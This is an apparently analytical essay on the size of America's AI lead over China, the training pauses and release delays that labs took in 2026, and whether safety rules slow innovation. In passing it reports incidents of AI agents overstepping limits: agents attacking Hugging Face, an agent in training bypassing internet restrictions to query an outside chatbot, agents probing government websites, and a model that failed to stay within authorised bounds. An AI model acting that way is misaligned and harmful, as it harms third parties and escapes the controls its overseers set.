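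The same evaluation shows how closely scores can bunch near full marks. On a set of contest mathematics problems, DeepSeek's model scored 97 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100, but on a private test of rewriting programs in another language, they scored 44 and 78 per cent respectively. GPT-5.5 leads by 460 points on CAISI's overall scale, which means that its odds of solving a given task are about 14 times as high. It would solve 93 per cent of the tasks that DeepSeek's model solves half the time.

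CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found a shorter lag. The model, released in June, matched an American model from December overall and one from February in cyber skills. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 then led some people to doubt that much of a lag remained. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote in July that China had "caught up in frontier AI", according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S. to couple of weeks*. The evaluation company Artificial Analysis ranked K3 behind only two American models.

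Moonshot's own figures were less decisive. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) counted 35 tests the company had published. K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of them and Claude Fable 5 on only 12. Fedasiuk may be right about some skills, but not about hacking, where the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) put K3 well below the newest American models.

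Reports since then seem to contradict each other. Bloomberg Intelligence measured the US-China gap at 9 per cent in May and 6 per cent in June (ChinaTechNews.com, *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, 2026). By October it was around 3 per cent, the lowest on record (China Daily, *China narrowing AI gap with US*, 2026). But in November, Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) warned that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind because of export controls, the state of China's own chips and a crackdown on distillation.

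Both trends could be real. Percentage gaps shrink as scores approach the top of a test, even if the follower is just as many months behind. The gap also depends on the pace of progress. Epoch AI reports that the best score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first models that reason step by step appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without such reasoning. A seven-month lag equals about 3.5 points at the slower rate and 8 at the faster one.

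Seven months is a reasonable central estimate for the general lead, and a cautious planner might use four. All these measurements depend on when models become available to testers, so they can miss models a lab keeps private. Anthropic had Mythos in April but didn't sell it to the public, and a Chinese lab could have an unreleased model too.

### What a short lead is worth

*How AI Innovation Becomes Geopolitical Power* (Foreign Affairs, 2026; posted by RAND, an American research organisation, on 3 December) argues that AI discoveries will spread quickly, including to rivals, so the US government has a short window in which to turn them into security capabilities. It calls for a "conversion machine", meaning the ability to anticipate and assess breakthroughs and put them to use before others do. It describes leading at the frontier as "essential but insufficient", because Washington must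 also use the lead to strengthen the country's competitiveness, resilience and military deterrent.

Michael Mazarr of RAND made a broader version of the argument in February, in *AI could determine national fates and reshuffle the deck of global power*. He argued that leading countries will also need AI skills in government and across society, and less bureaucracy.

If the RAND authors are right, the country with the better model puts it to use first only when

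*its own conversion time < lag + rival's conversion time.*

Suppose China is seven months behind and would need nine months to turn a new capability into a working defence system. It would finish 16 months after the American model appears. The United States would finish four months ahead if it needed 12 months for the same work, but two months behind if it needed 18, even with the better model. Cutting three months from procurement helps as much as adding three months to the lead. This makes China's AI Plus targets look sensible, since a country can make up for slightly weaker models by using them sooner.

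A safety review delays conversion only if nobody can start work in the meantime. Under Order 14409, government agencies get a model before anyone else, so military engineers could plan around it during the 30 days. Factories and hospitals would still have to wait. The argument is hard to test, though, because armies seldom publish how long they take to put new software into service. Some uses of a lead don't put anyone ahead. The PHP flaws, cited as an example of an AI discovery, led to a fix that Chinese websites could install as quickly as American ones.

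### The delays of 2026

The delays so far are easier to measure than the lead, although the companies have published few costs. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI had paused for two weeks some of the reinforcement learning meant to prepare its latest models for release. This stage of training rewards a model for completing tasks. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI said its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August.

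Anthropic's models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. In August, Anthropic said it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training for several weeks. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that this was "a good first step", but that the industry needed predictable pacing that outsiders could verify. To him, serious preventive controls still seemed to be missing.

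OpenAI's second pause was broader. On 20 September, an agent in a training run bypassed restrictions on internet access and asked an outside chatbot questions, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it was confident in new safeguards. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites.

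Later that month, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) reported that the company had dropped its October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within what it was authorised to do. OpenAI had released the model's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, to the public in September, but the public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

Anthropic announced the most recent delay on 30 November, postponing the main training stage of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. UA.News reports that Amodei said the company wanted better safeguards before it trained the model, and that no safety incident had caused the delay. Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from capability work to safety and security, and more than 100 other employees are following. It will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January.

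| Delay or limit | Cause | Length | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August training pause | Attack on Hugging Face | Two weeks; one large run on hold until 28 August | Lost training time |
| Anthropic's summer pause | Security concerns after break-ins during tests | Several weeks | Lost training and evaluation time |
| OpenAI's September pause | An agent that got around internet restrictions | No end date announced | Training, testing and tool use for its most capable models |
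| GPT-6.1 Astra | Failure to stay reliably within authorised limits | No new release date announced | The October release |
| GPT-6 Astra's cyber limits | OpenAI's highest cyber risk rating | From launch, with no fixed end | Advanced cyber help for users without special access |
| Anthropic's next flagship | Stronger safeguards before training | At least six weeks | About 1.6 to 1.7 index points, by the estimate below |

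No law caused these delays. The government caused two others in the summer, when it asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 for about 12 days and used export controls to take Anthropic's models offline for several weeks. Lighter regulation would have prevented few of the delays in the table, because the labs imposed them on themselves.

An older case suggests that a lab can recover from a longer delay. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic had held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months because it wasn't sure how safe the technology was. OpenAI launched ChatGPT before Claude came out and became much better known. Yet three years later, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was the top model in Stanford's comparison. One success doesn't show that every lab could recover from such a delay, and a start-up with less money might not have survived it.

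### Six weeks in index points

Epoch's latest estimate of the index's growth is 14 points a year, and Epoch AI's earlier work on how progress sped up in 2024 gave about 15. Six weeks at those rates is

*14 × 6/52 ≈ 1.6 points, or 15 × 6/52 ≈ 1.7 points.*

This difference is about a fifth of the 8-point gap between open-weight and closed models, and it is smaller than Epoch can measure with confidence. The uncertainty range for GPT-5.5's score runs from 155 to 166, so nobody could tell from two models' scores that one was six weeks late.

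The calculation probably overstates how much of its lead the United States would lose. Epoch's rate describes whichever company is ahead at the time, and when Anthropic waits, its competitors keep going. In mid-April 2026, the best publicly available models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were within about 1.6 points of one another. A six-week delay could therefore take a company from first place to third without reducing the country's lead. If a law made every American lab wait, the delay would reduce the country's lead as well.

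Anthropic's own loss could be larger or smaller than 1.7 points. Its smaller research projects are continuing, and Amodei expects them to make up for part of the delay, but the engineers who moved to safety teams may not return to capability work in January. Progress also comes in jumps, since a new flagship model can add several points on the day it appears. Between the model's planned release and its actual release, Anthropic is behind by the whole jump. If AI systems make research faster in 2027, a six-week delay will amount to more points than it does today.

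### What the attack on Hugging Face cost

The same accounting should include delays caused by too little caution. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face had to investigate, and it disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. Hugging Face doesn't appear to have published a figure for its losses.

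OpenAI lost at least two weeks to its August pause, and it didn't start its largest planned run until more than five weeks after it traced the attack. It also had to rewrite its safety rules and answer to a Senate investigation that Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened in September. The pause alone was longer than the government's 12-day restriction on GPT-5.6.

Suppose one more week of work on isolating the agents would have made such an attack less likely. If OpenAI counts only the two weeks it lost, the extra week saves time on average when it reduces the chance of an attack by more than 50 percentage points. If an incident delays the lab by six weeks, a reduction of 17 points is enough. A lab therefore has some selfish reason to be careful, even if it ignores its victims' losses.

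Other companies also lost time because of the attack. Amodei gave it as one of two reasons for his proposal to pace the whole industry, so one lab's failure may slow every lab. People who want the United States to move fast have as much reason to prevent another incident as people who want it to slow down.

### Whether rules slow innovation

Labs delayed their models voluntarily in 2026, but legislators want to know what compulsory safeguards would do. Abiri, who doubts that rules slow companies much, notes that much of the research on regulation and innovation concerns environmental rules. Michael Porter and Claas van der Linde argued in 1995 that well-designed environmental rules push companies to find improvements that offset part of the cost of complying, or even save more than that cost. Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato reviewed the empirical studies in 2017 and concluded that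 such rules generally have small effects on competitiveness and can lead to cleaner technology.

The review is better evidence than the 1995 argument, but its conclusion is more modest, since a finding of small effects doesn't establish benefits. Abiri goes further than either, writing that environmental standards "created Tesla and BYD". Both carmakers also benefited from government support for electric cars, so standards alone don't explain their success.

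It is also unclear how much of this applies to AI. An environmental rule can pay for itself if it leads a factory to waste less fuel. Testing a model for biological dangers doesn't make it cheaper to train, though better monitoring of agents might help a lab avoid a repeat of what happened in August. A small effect over ten years might not matter to a steelmaker, but a three-month delay in AI could use up nearly half of a seven-month lead. Environmental rules mostly change what companies invent, and safety rules might similarly lead to better safeguards and slower gains in capability, a result Biden would have counted as leadership but Trump would not.

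Angela Huyue Zhang, whom Abiri cites, argues that China's lenient approach to AI regulation may give its companies an advantage over European and American ones. That fits Sacks's worry better than Abiri's thesis, although she calls the advantage short-term.

There is little evidence yet on whether AI laws slow releases. California's statute on frontier models, SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish how they manage severe risks and to report serious incidents, but they don't need permission to release a model. In the first five months of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released at least eight models that appear in Epoch's data, including GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The law didn't stop these releases, but it applies to all the leading American labs, so there is no similar group without the law to show whether it slowed them.

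The EU's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025. Epoch's index has risen in a roughly straight line since September 2024, with no obvious slowdown after the EU duties or the Californian law took effect. This is some evidence against a large effect, but the scores are too uncertain to rule out a delay of a few weeks.

European labs were behind before the EU duties began. In May 2025, three months before the start date, Mistral Medium 3 scored about 12 points below OpenAI's o3. The duties can't have caused that gap unless Mistral had slowed down in anticipation of them.

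Labs could provide better evidence of how much caution slows releases by publishing the date each model was technically ready, the date it came out, and the reasons for any delay. Regulation is responsible for a delay caused by legal paperwork, but not for one caused by a shortage of chips. A delay because testing found a serious fault may have prevented more harm than it caused.

### When a delay loses the lead

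As with the 30-day reviews, the effect on a lab's lead depends largely on whether it can keep training its next model while it holds the current one back. If it can, its technical lead might grow. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is 6 to 7 months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow American work so closely. Chinese labs distil American models and adopt methods that American labs have already proved, so if American labs hold their models back for six more months, Chinese labs have to wait about six more months for new material.

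The American labs would still lose sales during a long wait. ChinaTalk argues that Chinese labs wouldn't necessarily gain those sales, and 80,000 Hours notes that China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10 per cent of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. The strategy also depends on security, since a rival that can steal an unreleased model doesn't have to wait for its release.

A delay to development is more dangerous. The lead that remains is roughly

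*lead − time lost × (1 − c),*

where *c* is the time the follower loses for each month the leader loses. If the follower works independently, *c* is 0. If it can't progress without new American models, *c* is 1. Nobody has measured *c* for China. The table starts from a seven-month lead and compares 0 with a guess of 0.5.

| Development time lost | Follower unaffected (*c* = 0) | Follower loses half as much (*c* = 0.5) |
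|---|---|---|
| Six weeks, once | 5.6 months ahead | 6.3 months ahead |
| 90 days, once | 4 months ahead | 5.5 months ahead |
| 90 days for each of three models | 2 months behind | 2.5 months ahead |
| One year | 5 months behind | 1 month ahead |
| Two years | 17 months behind | 5 months behind |

A single short delay doesn't lose the lead in either column. Even a four-month lead would still be more than two and a half months after a six-week delay. This is also true in the bold version of the race argument, because a leader still finishes first if the delay is shorter than its lead. Repeated delays are more serious, and Amodei's 60-to-90-day wait would apply to each much more capable model. But the wait restricts only what a lab may do with the new model, so each one would set development back by less than the full 90 days.

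If a pause lasts a year or more, its outcome depends almost entirely on *c*. A value of 0.5 may be too optimistic at first, because Chinese labs would still have seven months of American progress to study when American labs stopped, and would slow down only as they ran out of it. A long pause therefore needs either an agreement with China or very good reasons to think that Chinese progress depends on American labs.

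A limit on computing power would shorten America's lead by less than it may seem. Heffernan cites an IFP analysis in which America's 16-fold advantage in training compute would give it a lead of about 13 months if China couldn't distil American models. Sixteen is four doublings, so if that relationship holds, halving American labs' computing power would shorten the lead by about a quarter, or a little over three months. ChinaTalk expects such restrictions to use up part of the lead but probably not all of it.

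Amodei wrote in September that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian countries. That makes the size of the lead a condition for safety, but American officials and experts haven't agreed on how large it has to be. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports asking people in Washington how far ahead was far enough and getting no clear answer. She fears that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against slowing down. If the government named a figure in advance, such as six months on CAISI's measure, outsiders could at least check whether the country had reached it.
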